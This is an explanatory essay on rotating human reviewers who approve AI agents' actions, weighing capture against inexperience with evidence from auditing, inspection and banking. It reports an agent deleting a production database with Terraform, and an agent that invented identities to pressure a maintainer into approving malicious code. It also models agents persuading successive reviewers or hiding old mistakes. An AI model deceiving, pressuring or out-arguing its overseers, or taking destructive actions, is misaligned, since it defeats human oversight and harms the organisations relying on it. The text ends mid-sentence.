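# Rotating Inexperienced Reviewers onto AI Approval Duties: What It Costs in Oversight Quality

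## What does a reviewer of AI actions do, and why keep changing the person?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software. It reads files, runs commands, changes settings and sends messages. Organisations that give agents access to important systems usually require a person, the reviewer, to approve some of those actions before the agent can take them. This is one form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as deliberate human activity to monitor an AI system and step in where necessary. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

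Rotation means replacing reviewers on a schedule, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Accounting firms and regulators have long rotated people, on the theory that someone who deals with the same party for years starts to see things that party's way. The same theory can be applied to people who review AI actions, but the replacement often knows less than the person who left.

### One request, from proposal to decision

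In an invented example, a company sells concert tickets online and runs its website, databases and backups on rented cloud servers, which an AI agent maintains. During a routine check, the agent finds that a database server, orders-2, has had no connections in the past week. It proposes to delete the server as a leftover copy from last month's migration, which would save $400 a month. But the accounting department reads refund records from orders-2 on the first of every month, and no other server holds them.

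Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives guidance on handling such requests in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Fixed rules should first sort each request by risk. The rules should not depend on a language model, because text that misleads the agent could mislead the sorting too. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one person's approval, and a deletion falls into a stricter tier. When approval is needed, the workflow pauses and an approval application shows the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences. The reviewer then approves or refuses. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system blocks it. A log records who decided what and when. AWS warns against sending reviewers every trivial action, which produces rubber-stamping, and against showing them actions without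 context.

Something close to the orders-2 case happened in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted a platform holding two and a half years of course data. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description, and had just moved to a new computer. Terraform's record of what already existed was still on the old one, so the agent began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told it to delete only the duplicates. Partway through, the agent unpacked the old record, which described the real platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent said it would run Terraform's destroy command instead because this would be "cleaner and simpler", that seemed logical to him. The command deleted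 the database, the network and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident and traced it to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. There was no formal approval prompt before the destroy command, but Grigorev could have stopped it, and deciding whether to do so required the same judgement as a reviewer's decision.

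### What the reviewer has to know

To refuse the orders-2 request, a reviewer can draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- The subject matter. Someone who knows cloud databases knows that deleting a server can delete its automatic backups as well, and will want a separate copy first.
- This system's normal state and history. Someone who has worked at the company for a few months knows about accounting's monthly report, and knows that a quiet week means nothing.
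- How this AI tends to fail. Someone who has read a few hundred of its requests knows that it calls a server unused after checking only the last seven days.

Any of these would be enough to hold the request up, though only the fact about accounting shows that it is flatly wrong.

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complain that people prescribe a "human in the loop" without saying whether that human should understand the business process or the AI tool and where it might fail. Passi and Singh (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, treat knowledge of a system's limits as a condition for intervening at all, since a pause button does not help a person who cannot tell when to press it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver must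 judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions.

Reviewers can easily underrate the history behind a request, because the request itself may not show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. In a test of similar requests with 80 volunteers, those who saw a bare prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps still approved 32.5%. A good screen can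 therefore supply part of what a newcomer lacks, but a log of one task would not cover the accounting department's habits.

A newcomer can lack one kind of knowledge and have the others, and it matters a good deal which is missing. A subject novice is new to cloud engineering and may not know what deleting a server does. A system novice may have run databases for twenty years but joined the ticket company on Monday. A role novice knows the field and the company, and may even have built orders-2, but has never reviewed an AI's requests and doesn't know how this agent tends to go wrong. Some people, such as a temporary worker hired to clear the approval queue, are all three.

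Grigorev fits none of these descriptions, because he had already run the platform on Terraform. The deletion got through because a picture of the system had gone out of date with a change of laptop. Experience with a system becomes less useful when the system changes, so a long-serving reviewer can become something like a system novice even if no one is replaced.

### The case for moving people on

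The AI that submits the requests may be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mostly because they produced more information faster. At least one agent has tried to persuade a real reviewer. According to the *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent in a July 2026 test by the institute invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

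Persuasion, familiarity and self-interest can each lead to capture, the loss of a reviewer's independent judgement to the party under review. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that human regulators often rotate staff to prevent "cognitive capture", in which overseers take on the assumptions and blind spots of the bodies they regulate. With an AI, this could happen gradually, as a reviewer sees months of requests that nearly all turn out fine and looks a little less closely each week. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, recommend rotation after finding that people reviewing AI agents' code approved more and commented less with experience, although the study cannot rule out that the code had improved.

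Rotation works against capture in two ways. First, it limits the time available to influence a reviewer. If the arguments that persuade a particular reviewer take months to find or to take effect, a six-week term interrupts the process, which has to start again with someone new. Second, rotation removes the reviewer's stake in past decisions. Suppose the reviewer at the ticket company approved last month's migration because the agent said orders-2 was only a copy. Refusing the deletion now would mean admitting that the approval was a mistake. A newcomer has approved nothing, so they lose nothing by asking what is on the server. The fresh look is the extra detection that companies hope to get from a reviewer with no earlier approvals to defend.

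There is some reason to doubt the claim about time, though. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people on support for a universal basic income. One openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments wherever they fitted shifted it by 1 point, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. The result does not show that long exposure is harmless, because the study measured political views rather than approval decisions, and 40% of the covert group never met an argument on the subject. But a request for approval is much more like the open conversation than the covert one, because the agent states what it proposes and why every time. If one exchange can have that much effect,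 the reviewer is exposed from the first day, and a short term protects only against any influence that builds up afterwards.

### The case against

A system novice reviewing the orders-2 request sees seven quiet days and a tidy explanation, and has nothing to compare them with. The fresh look depends on the reviewer noticing something odd, which is hard for someone who does not know what is normal. Gaube and colleagues make the general point that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. Each handover to a novice lowers that ability, while the agent may keep its records.

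A newcomer can ask questions, but the answers may come from the agent. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on 72 consultants who tried to check the answers of GPT-4, an older model. When they pushed back, the model produced more supporting figures, then apologies and flattery, but kept its original conclusion. If the agent behaves the same way, newcomers will be exposed to the most persuasion because they have the most to ask.

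Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer who saw accounting's report listed in the company's calendar but approved the deletion anyway, because the agent sounded sure, shows automation bias, whereas one who could not have known about the report is merely ignorant. A novice can fail in either way. Experience alone does not solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of the developers who reviewed AI-written code carefully still often approved some kinds of agent action without a close look.

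Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and they also recommend giving oversight only to people with the expertise to evaluate what the AI produces. Both recommendations are sensible, but a company with three cloud engineers may be unable to follow both.

### Counting what gets through

Two measures describe how well a reviewer does. The detection rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by refusing everything. Hossain and colleagues report approval rates instead. With their most elaborate screen, which also summed up the combined effect of the agent's steps, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones, which gives a detection rate of 75.8%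 and a wrongful refusal rate of 14.2%. With the bare prompt, the detection rate was 45.0% and the wrongful refusal rate was 8.3%, so people refused more bad requests with the elaborate screen but also somewhat more good ones.

Suppose that the ticket company's agent submits 1,000 requests and that 20 of them are dangerous (these figures are invented). A reviewer who detects 50% of the dangerous requests stops 10 and lets 10 through. If the replacement detects only 20%, 16 get through. The handover has let through six more dangerous actions, and one of them may be orders-2. The same number get through if a veteran's detection rate slides from 50% to 20% through capture, and in that case a competent stranger who detects 50% would stop those six again.

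The company would have trouble noticing either change. At 20 requests a day, a reviewer on a term of ten working days sees 200 requests, of which about 4 are dangerous. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 20% has an 18% chance of catching at least two of those four, which would make them look as good as a colleague whose true rate is 50%. Refusals are also a poor guide. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 harmless requests in the full thousand, each makes 49 mistaken refusals. The better reviewer makes only 10 correct ones and the worse makes 4, so both seem mainly to obstruct work.

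*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad requests, called seeded errors, in with the real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This estimates the detection rate without waiting for a disaster. Repeating the test over a reviewer's term can also hint at why errors are missed. Automation bias can be at full strength on the first day, while capture takes time to develop. A detection rate that starts low and climbs suggests inexperience, while one that starts high and falls suggests capture or fatigue.

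### Rotation without novices

Rotation reduces detection when unprepared people take over, but a company can rotate trained reviewers instead. The ticket company could train four of its own engineers and have each take a month in turn. The agent would still face a different person every month, and whoever received the orders-2 request would still know about accounting. However, a small company may not have four engineers to train, and a reviewer who comes back in May has a reason to defend the approvals they gave in January.

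No one has directly measured how large the gain and the loss are for AI approvals, and no study found so far has randomly assigned AI reviewers to short or long terms. The evidence comes mostly from auditing, inspection and medicine, and some of it fits the ticket company better than the rest. An accountant in the first year with a client is a system novice, a qualified professional who does not yet know that client, and is quite a close match for the engineer who joined on Monday. Medical trainees who receive wrong advice from a machine are closer to subject novices. The evidence on capture fits less well. A firm under audit can offer its auditor fees, friendship or a job, while an AI agent can influence its reviewer mostly through arguments and a long run of requests that turned out fine. Findings about what people miss when they are new to a place should therefore transfer better than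 findings about how they lose their independence.

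## What does frequent turnover protect against?

A reviewer who has approved an AI agent's requests for a year may do the job worse than on the first day, for any of three reasons. The first is capture by the agent, a loss of independence. The second is complacency, a loss of attention through repetition. After months without a problem, the reviewer may read only the first line of a request before approving it. The third is loss of skill. Even an independent and attentive reviewer may forget how database changes go wrong after a year of approving them without making any.

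At the ticket company, capture, complacency or lost skill could each let the deletion of orders-2 through, and the log would look the same. Changing the reviewer doesn't help equally with all three. It removes a captured reviewer, so the agent has to win over someone else. It also reduces complacency, but only until the work stops feeling new to the replacement. Whether it helps with lost skill depends on where the replacement comes from. Someone who has spent the year running databases by hand is better at spotting a bad request than the previous reviewer, but someone who has spent it on another approval queue probably isn't.

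### Inspectors who return to the same site

Inspection offers some of the best field evidence, because agencies sometimes send the same person back to a site and sometimes send someone new. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After accounting for some inspectors being stricter than others, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think the likely reason is that inspectors look harder the first time they see a place. On that explanation, returning inspectors had become complacent by their second visit, rather than captured by the restaurants.

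Suppose a reviewer at the ticket company starts out catching 50% of dangerous requests, then loses attention in the same proportion and catches about 43%. Among 20 dangerous requests, a fresh colleague of equal skill would stop one or two more. A newcomer who catches 40% at best would stop fewer than the bored veteran from the first day. The Florida result therefore supports rotation among people of similar ability, since the new inspectors there were new to the restaurant but not to inspecting.

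Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a smaller effect in a larger set of records. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one company that checks suppliers of clothes, electronics and toys for violations such as child labour and blocked exits. They compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for factories fixing problems between audits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so the difference is unlikely to come from lenient auditors returning to better factories. The records do not show whether returning auditors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass.

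In the same audits, teams reported more violations the longer their most senior member had worked at the auditing company, though each extra year added less. The coefficients imply that a team whose senior member had five years there reported roughly 20% more violations than a team whose senior member had one. Each extra training course also added a little. On these figures, the loss from sending a beginner is several times the gain of about 4% from sending someone new to the factory. The best choice would be an experienced auditor who has never visited the factory. At the ticket company, that would be an engineer with long experience reviewing agents who is new to this one.

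Audits reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them than when the buyer did, which is twice the effect of having a returning auditor. An AI agent mostly can't capture its reviewers by paying them.

All these figures count reported violations, but a longer list doesn't always mean a better inspection. Short and colleagues cite older research in which new government inspectors, unsure which violations were dangerous, reported all of them. In approval work, that habit would lead to wrongful refusals. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, a study of medical-device factories, avoids the problem by checking whether the factory later had to recall a product. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably when the investigator was new to the site, but less and less reliably as the same investigator returned. The hazard of a recall (the rate at which recalls occur)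 was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

The 57% figure is based on few cases. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. An investigator may also return to a plant because it is troubled, in which case part of the extra risk comes from the plant itself. Still, the loss of predictive power is more worrying than a drop in violation counts, because a company relies on approvals to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. An approval that no longer does so is worth very little, no matter how rarely the reviewer rejects an action.

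The evidence from inspectors is hard to apply to AI reviewers because an inspector's first visit covers the whole kitchen or factory and the next may be months away, while a reviewer who handles 20 requests a day sees a second one within the hour. The closest equivalent to a first visit is probably the first days or weeks of a reviewer's term, when the reviewer is still learning what the system contains. None of these studies shows how long that period of closer attention would last.

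### Loan officers who know that a successor is coming

Rotation can also change what people do before they leave. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examined a large bank in Argentina whose rules recommended moving each loan officer off a borrower after three years. The officers recommended how much to lend and rated each month how likely the borrower was to repay, so they were grading their own decisions, much as a reviewer does when a new request depends on something they approved last month.

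During the first two years with a borrower, the officers' ratings grew more optimistic and less accurate. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1, the safest rating, once the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the third year, when rotation was near, the gap in default rates between the two groups was 28 percentage points. The officers seem to have known which borrowers were in trouble and to have started admitting it only when a colleague was about to look. The same improvement appeared when the officer ended up staying past the third year, so expecting a successor was enough to cause it. Computer-generated ratings based on the borrowers' accounts showed no such pattern.

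Hertzberg and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of reputation. The bank starts by giving even odds that an officer is able. An able officer makes a sound loan with probability *p* and a weak one with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, an able officer notices with probability *q* and a weak one with probability 1 − *q*. A simplified calculation, with invented values of 0.8 for *p* and 0.6 for *q*, shows how a successor changes the officer's choice:

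- An officer who reports their own bad loan has made a mistake but noticed it. The probability of doing both is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for an able officer and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for a weak one. The bank now puts the chance that the officer is able at 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%.
- An officer whose bad loan comes to light through a successor has made a mistake and apparently missed it. The probabilities are 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or 14%.

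An officer who expects no successor can stay quiet, keep the original 50% and hope that the loan recovers. Once a successor is due, confessing does the officer less harm than being exposed. The officers' careers at the bank matched the model. When a successor exposed a problem, the amount of business the officer later managed fell by two to four times as much as when the officer reported it before the handover. New officers faced no penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months, because nobody blamed them for it.

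Around a scheduled handover, the incoming loan officer's ratings predicted default as well as the outgoing officer's did. That is encouraging for rotation, but the newcomers were professionals who took over a file of financial statements and repayment records.

Rotation can do harm when little information is on file. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so officers judged them on impressions that no successor could check. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Officers seem to have taken less care over loans that would fall due under a successor. Even loans that were due to pass to a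 successor but stayed with the original officer did worse, which suggests that the carelessness began before the handover. The one exception involved recorded information, as officers close to leaving were less willing to lend to people with a past default on record.

Approvals of AI actions could resemble either bank. A log shows who approved the deletion of orders-2 and when, but not whether that person inspected the server. Suppose the reviewer's term ends on the 30th and accounting discovers the missing refund records on the 1st. If the log records only the approval, the outgoing reviewer can blame the agent's explanation, and the incoming one can truthfully say the deletion happened before they started. If the reviewer had to record what they checked, a successor could see what they missed, and knowing this might make the reviewer check more carefully. The effect also depends on the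 reviewer having a reputation to protect, which a temporary worker hired to clear the queue may not have.

### Skill that fades with use of AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. Many clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors work without this help once they are used to it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

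The decline is large and quick, but nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random. The review notes that a different mix of patients, the season or a general trend could account for some of it, and that its search found no other direct evidence of such skill loss. Another commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution. For beginners, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. Among the six doctors it studied, those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. That sample is too small to settle the matter, but AI could plausibly teach newcomers what to look for and also make experts look less carefully.

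The Polish doctors kept performing colonoscopies, but a reviewer of AI actions may stop doing the underlying work altogether. Mitchell and colleagues fear that overseeing an AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. To prevent this, they propose rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend regular practice without AI, so that a company keeps people who understand the work. At the ticket company, the outgoing reviewer would go back to running databases by hand for a while. Replacing that person with another full-time approver would satisfy a rotation rule without maintaining anyone's skills. If the whole engineering team already leaves its database work to the agent, the company has nobody with unaffected skills to rotate in.

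### Does an AI's influence need time?

Short terms protect against persuasion only if it builds up gradually. In Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income, one open conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was 1 percentage point and may be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people had used the covert chatbot's platform for four weeks before the arguments started, while the open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside a survey. Trust in the covert chatbot's platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

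A single discussion can also have a lasting influence. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot gave some people a favourable picture of social media and others a balanced one. Those who heard the favourable version became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If one exchange convinces a reviewer that quiet servers are safe to delete, the belief may well outlast that request.

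The eight-week result is weak evidence against gradual influence, though, because people met very few arguments. Those whose chatbot argued for a basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it in the whole period, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The total effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from two or three passing remarks per person. If every remark added the same amount, which nobody has shown, about 25 of them would match the open conversation's 0.36. A reviewer at the ticket company reads 20 requests a day, each with an argument attached. On that assumption, gradual influence would reach 0.36 in little more than a day, and a six-week term would be much too long to interrupt it.

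The evidence on immediate influence is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, conversations on British political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes. AI moved opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The persuaders and their targets were strangers, so the AI had no relationship to build on.

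In these experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue: 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. If approval decisions work the same way, a novice in the subject would be somewhat easier for the agent to persuade than the veteran they replace. The AI also wrote more and faster, producing 294 words almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Limiting how much the agent may write to its reviewer could therefore reduce its persuasive power from the first request, which rotation cannot do. However, the limit might also cut out facts that the reviewer needs.

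### If one conversation is enough

If an agent can persuade a stranger in a quarter of an hour, it can persuade each new reviewer in turn, and it may already know which arguments worked on the last one. Rotation would then offer little protection against persuasion, and for some requests it would make matters worse. Suppose any given reviewer has a 30% chance of accepting the agent's case for deleting orders-2, and that someone who refuses once will keep refusing. With one permanent reviewer, the chance of deletion is 30%. If the agent instead asks four reviewers in succession, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The company can prevent this by keeping refusals in force across handovers, so that a new reviewer cannot reverse one without hearing from the person who refused.

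Rotation becomes an advantage when the harm requires a series of approvals. An agent that had to get a suspicious change past all four reviewers would succeed with probability 0.3⁴, less than 1%, whereas a single reviewer who had accepted the agent's view might approve every step. This calculation is exact only if the reviewers' decisions are independent, and they are not fully independent, because an argument that works on one database engineer will probably work on the next. Even so, rotation looks more useful against a slow accumulation of permissions than against a single irreversible deletion.

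A competent reviewer should still be harder to persuade than a survey participant, because approval decisions differ from political opinions. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and no one can look up the right answer during the conversation. A reviewer can look up whether orders-2 holds refund records, has a duty to be suspicious, and may have to explain a mistake to an angry accounting department. But AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Giving to a good cause is very different from approving a harmful command, and no experiment here tested approvals directly. However, reviewers are only protected if they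 check, and one who does not know that accounting uses the server may not know what to look up.

The other reply is that a successor may notice what a predecessor let pass. To hide an old mistake, the agent would have to persuade the new reviewer too. The best evidence for this is that loan officers reported bad news freely in their first six months. Turnover does not help with orders-2, which is gone by the time a new reviewer arrives. It could help if January's reviewer had given the agent permanent permission to delete servers, because February's reviewer could question that permission. But a factory auditor on a first visit can see a blocked exit even if nobody mentions it, while an approval queue shows only new requests. A new reviewer will find the old permission only if the company sets aside time at the start of each term to review what the agent is already allowed to do.

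## Do auditors make more errors in their first year?

A publicly traded company must publish accounts every year and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The company's managers prepare the accounts. The auditors gather evidence, such as contracts and bank records, and give an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules. Auditors can withhold a clean opinion, much as a reviewer can refuse an AI agent's request, and both get much of their information from the party they are checking.

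Auditors in their first year with a client are system novices. Researchers have compared them with established auditors across many thousands of audits, partly because governments keep debating whether to make companies change auditors more often. The results depend a good deal on who is new. Nearly everyone on the audit is new to the client when a company changes its accounting firm, but most of the team can stay when the firm replaces only the lead partner, the senior accountant in charge.

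### Failures in the early years

In 2002 the accounting firm Deloitte told an Australian parliamentary committee that, according to American research, the first two years of an audit were "quite ineffective". Deloitte had an interest in this finding, which was an argument against laws that would make it hand its clients to competitors. Its letter, *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), reproduces the research in full, a paper by Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan titled *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (2002).

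US auditors have to warn readers if they seriously doubt that a client will survive the coming year. Geiger and Raghunandan checked for this warning in the last audit reports of 117 companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998 after showing signs of financial trouble. Only half of the reports contained one. Auditors were less likely to have given a warning in their early years with a client, even after the researchers allowed for the company's size, the depth of its trouble, whether it had defaulted on debts and how long after the report it went bankrupt. The difference tapered off after about five years. Only 13 of the companies had a first-year auditor, so the study is better evidence about the first few years than about the first year alone.

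In the terms used for AI reviewers, these auditors had a detection rate of about 50%, with a lower rate among the newer ones. The study left out companies that received a warning and then survived, the equivalent of wrongful refusals. Long-serving auditors may therefore have judged better or simply given more warnings.

Geiger and Raghunandan offer two explanations for the early failures. First, new auditors know less about the client's business and may be less sceptical of its managers' plans. Second, they have the most to lose by upsetting the client, because accounting firms often charge less than the first audit costs them and expect to recover the loss later. Only the lack of knowledge has a close parallel in AI approvals, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

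Read and Yezegel (2016) found more mixed results in a later study, *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients*, which examined 401 bankruptcies from 2002 to 2008. At the four largest accounting firms (the Big 4), they found no link between an auditor's tenure and a missing warning. At smaller firms, auditors more often failed to warn in their first years with a client. The difference could be because large firms can give new teams standard procedures and industry specialists, or because they depend less on any one client's fees.

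Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was also more likely in the first three years of the relationship between auditor and client, and found no sign that it became more likely when the relationship was long. They compared companies that had been caught reporting fraudulently between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had not.

All three studies judge auditors by what happened to their clients. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) instead uses the grades that one Big 4 firm's internal reviewers gave to 265 of its US audits. Such reviewers look at whether the auditors collected enough evidence and followed the proper procedures, so an audit can earn a good grade even if the client later fails. First-year audits received lower grades, even though they took more hours of work than audits in later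 years. Grades improved soon after the first year and declined again when tenure became very long.

The averages combine very different results for private and public companies. *Have You Kept Your Auditor Too Long*, a University of Kentucky summary of the same research, reports that grades for audits of private companies improved quickly after the first year, then fell with very long tenure until they were no better than first-year grades. For companies with public investors, grades rose slowly and were not significantly above the first-year level until the auditor had served for more than 13 years. The researchers think that markets and regulators kept auditors of public companies disciplined. If that is right, long service is most dangerous where nobody else is watching, which is usually the case for an approval queue inside a private company.

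### Troubled companies change auditors more often

New auditors may have a high failure rate because they take on worse clients, rather than because they are new. A company with bad accounts is more likely to quarrel with its auditor and look for a more lenient one, and an auditor who senses trouble may resign. Economists call this reverse causation, because the bad accounts cause the short tenure.

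The effect can be large even if every auditor is equally skilled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies keep bad accounts, and in one year 30 of those 100 change auditors, compared with 81 of the other 900. Then 27% of the new auditors' 111 clients keep bad accounts, compared with 8% of the established auditors' 889 clients. Failures would be more than three times as common in first-year audits.

Real figures show a gap of about that size. *Data Points* (2025), from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, examines serious restatements, in which a company tells investors to stop relying on accounts it has already published. It reports that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with a serious restatement had changed auditors in the year before announcing it. Among all companies, 11% change auditors in a year. About 3% of companies make a serious restatement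 each year, so these figures imply a yearly rate of roughly 8% among companies that had just changed auditors and 2.4% among those that had not.

Troubled companies switching auditors could explain the whole difference. So could new auditors catching their predecessors' mistakes, because a restatement corrects accounts that someone has already approved. The new auditors had been there for less than a year when the restatements were announced, so their predecessors had probably approved many of the faulty accounts. The PCAOB published the comparison without analyzing causes, so it doesn't prove that new auditors are either careless or vigilant.

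The internal grades that Bell and colleagues used are less prone to this problem because they measure the auditor's work, not the state of the client's books. But messy books may still be harder to audit well.

### How long a misstatement survives

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, avoided much of the difficulty. They studied only companies whose accounts had contained a misstatement, meaning a material error or a deception, and measured how long it lasted. They counted the auditor's tenure up to the year the misstatement began. If a company hired its auditor in 2001 and its accounts were wrong for 2005 and 2006, the tenure is four years and the duration is two. Because the tenure is fixed when the misstatement starts, a long misstatement cannot be the reason for a short tenure.

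A misstatement's duration is the number of consecutive annual reports that contained it. A misstatement that appeared in a quarterly report but not in the annual one has a duration of zero, because auditors check only the annual accounts, which were right. Across 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013, the average duration was 1.18 years. It was 0.92 years when the auditor had served for three years or less and 1.49 years when the auditor had served for at least eleven.

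Much of that difference came from the companies. Those with long-serving auditors tended to be larger, for instance, and errors in large companies take longer to find. Singer and Zhang therefore estimated an equation of the form

log(1 + duration) = *a* + *b* × tenure + other characteristics of the company,

where the other characteristics include size, debt, losses and the complexity of the business. With these held constant, misstatements under short-serving auditors were about 9.4% shorter than under auditors with four to ten years' service, and those under long-serving auditors were about 6.4% longer. On an average misstatement, either difference amounts to a matter of weeks. The slowdown also began early. In the first ten years, each extra year of tenure lengthened a misstatement by about 2%, and beyond ten years the researchers found no further change.

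This seems to contradict the early-failure studies, and Singer and Zhang note that most earlier research favours long tenure. But their sample contains only misstatements that somebody eventually found. If a first-year auditor overlooked an error and nobody else ever noticed it, the company never restated its accounts and does not appear in the sample. The sample also doesn't show whether the auditor, the company or the government found each error. The result therefore supports only the claim that, among errors that are eventually found, those made under newer auditors are found somewhat sooner.

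### The forced switch of 2002

Better evidence for the value of a fresh look comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, in 2002 after the Enron scandal. All its clients had to find another auditor, whether their accounts were good or bad. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one thing for reasons that have little to do with the outcome they are studying.

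Singer and Zhang identified 87 former Andersen clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 and were still undiscovered when the new auditor arrived. They matched each one with up to ten clients of other large firms, 868 in all, that were similar in size, had misstatements that began in the same quarter and kept their auditors throughout. Misstatements lasted an average of 2.98 years at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 years at the others, a difference of about five and a half months that remained significant after adjusting for the companies' characteristics.

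A further check suggests that the benefit came from the new people. Some clients followed their old Andersen team to its new employer, so they changed firms but kept familiar auditors. Singer and Zhang could not observe which clients did this, so they scored each company from zero to five on traits that earlier research had linked to following the team. The benefit shrank as the score rose, and by their estimates it would vanish at about four. The ticket company could lose the benefit of rotation in a similar way if it handed approvals to a contractor but moved the same engineer there to review them.

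The new auditors may have looked harder because Andersen was disgraced. Singer and Zhang tested this by comparing clients of the Andersen offices behind the worst scandals, such as Houston, with clients of its other offices, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against that explanation, but in 2002 any accountant taking over from Andersen had good reason to distrust its past work, whichever office it came from. Part of those five and a half months may therefore be due to distrust. A reviewer who takes over from a respected colleague in a routine rotation has no such reason to look harder.

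### Missing new errors while finding old ones

Auditors new to a client can miss more of this year's errors and still be quicker to find errors that last year's audit missed. Knowing the client helps a great deal in catching new errors, because many look odd only to someone who knows what is normal there. But it can also make old errors harder to find, since a returning auditor tends to repeat the tests that missed them before.

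The usual measures mix the two together. Singer and Zhang point out that the chance of a restatement is a product:

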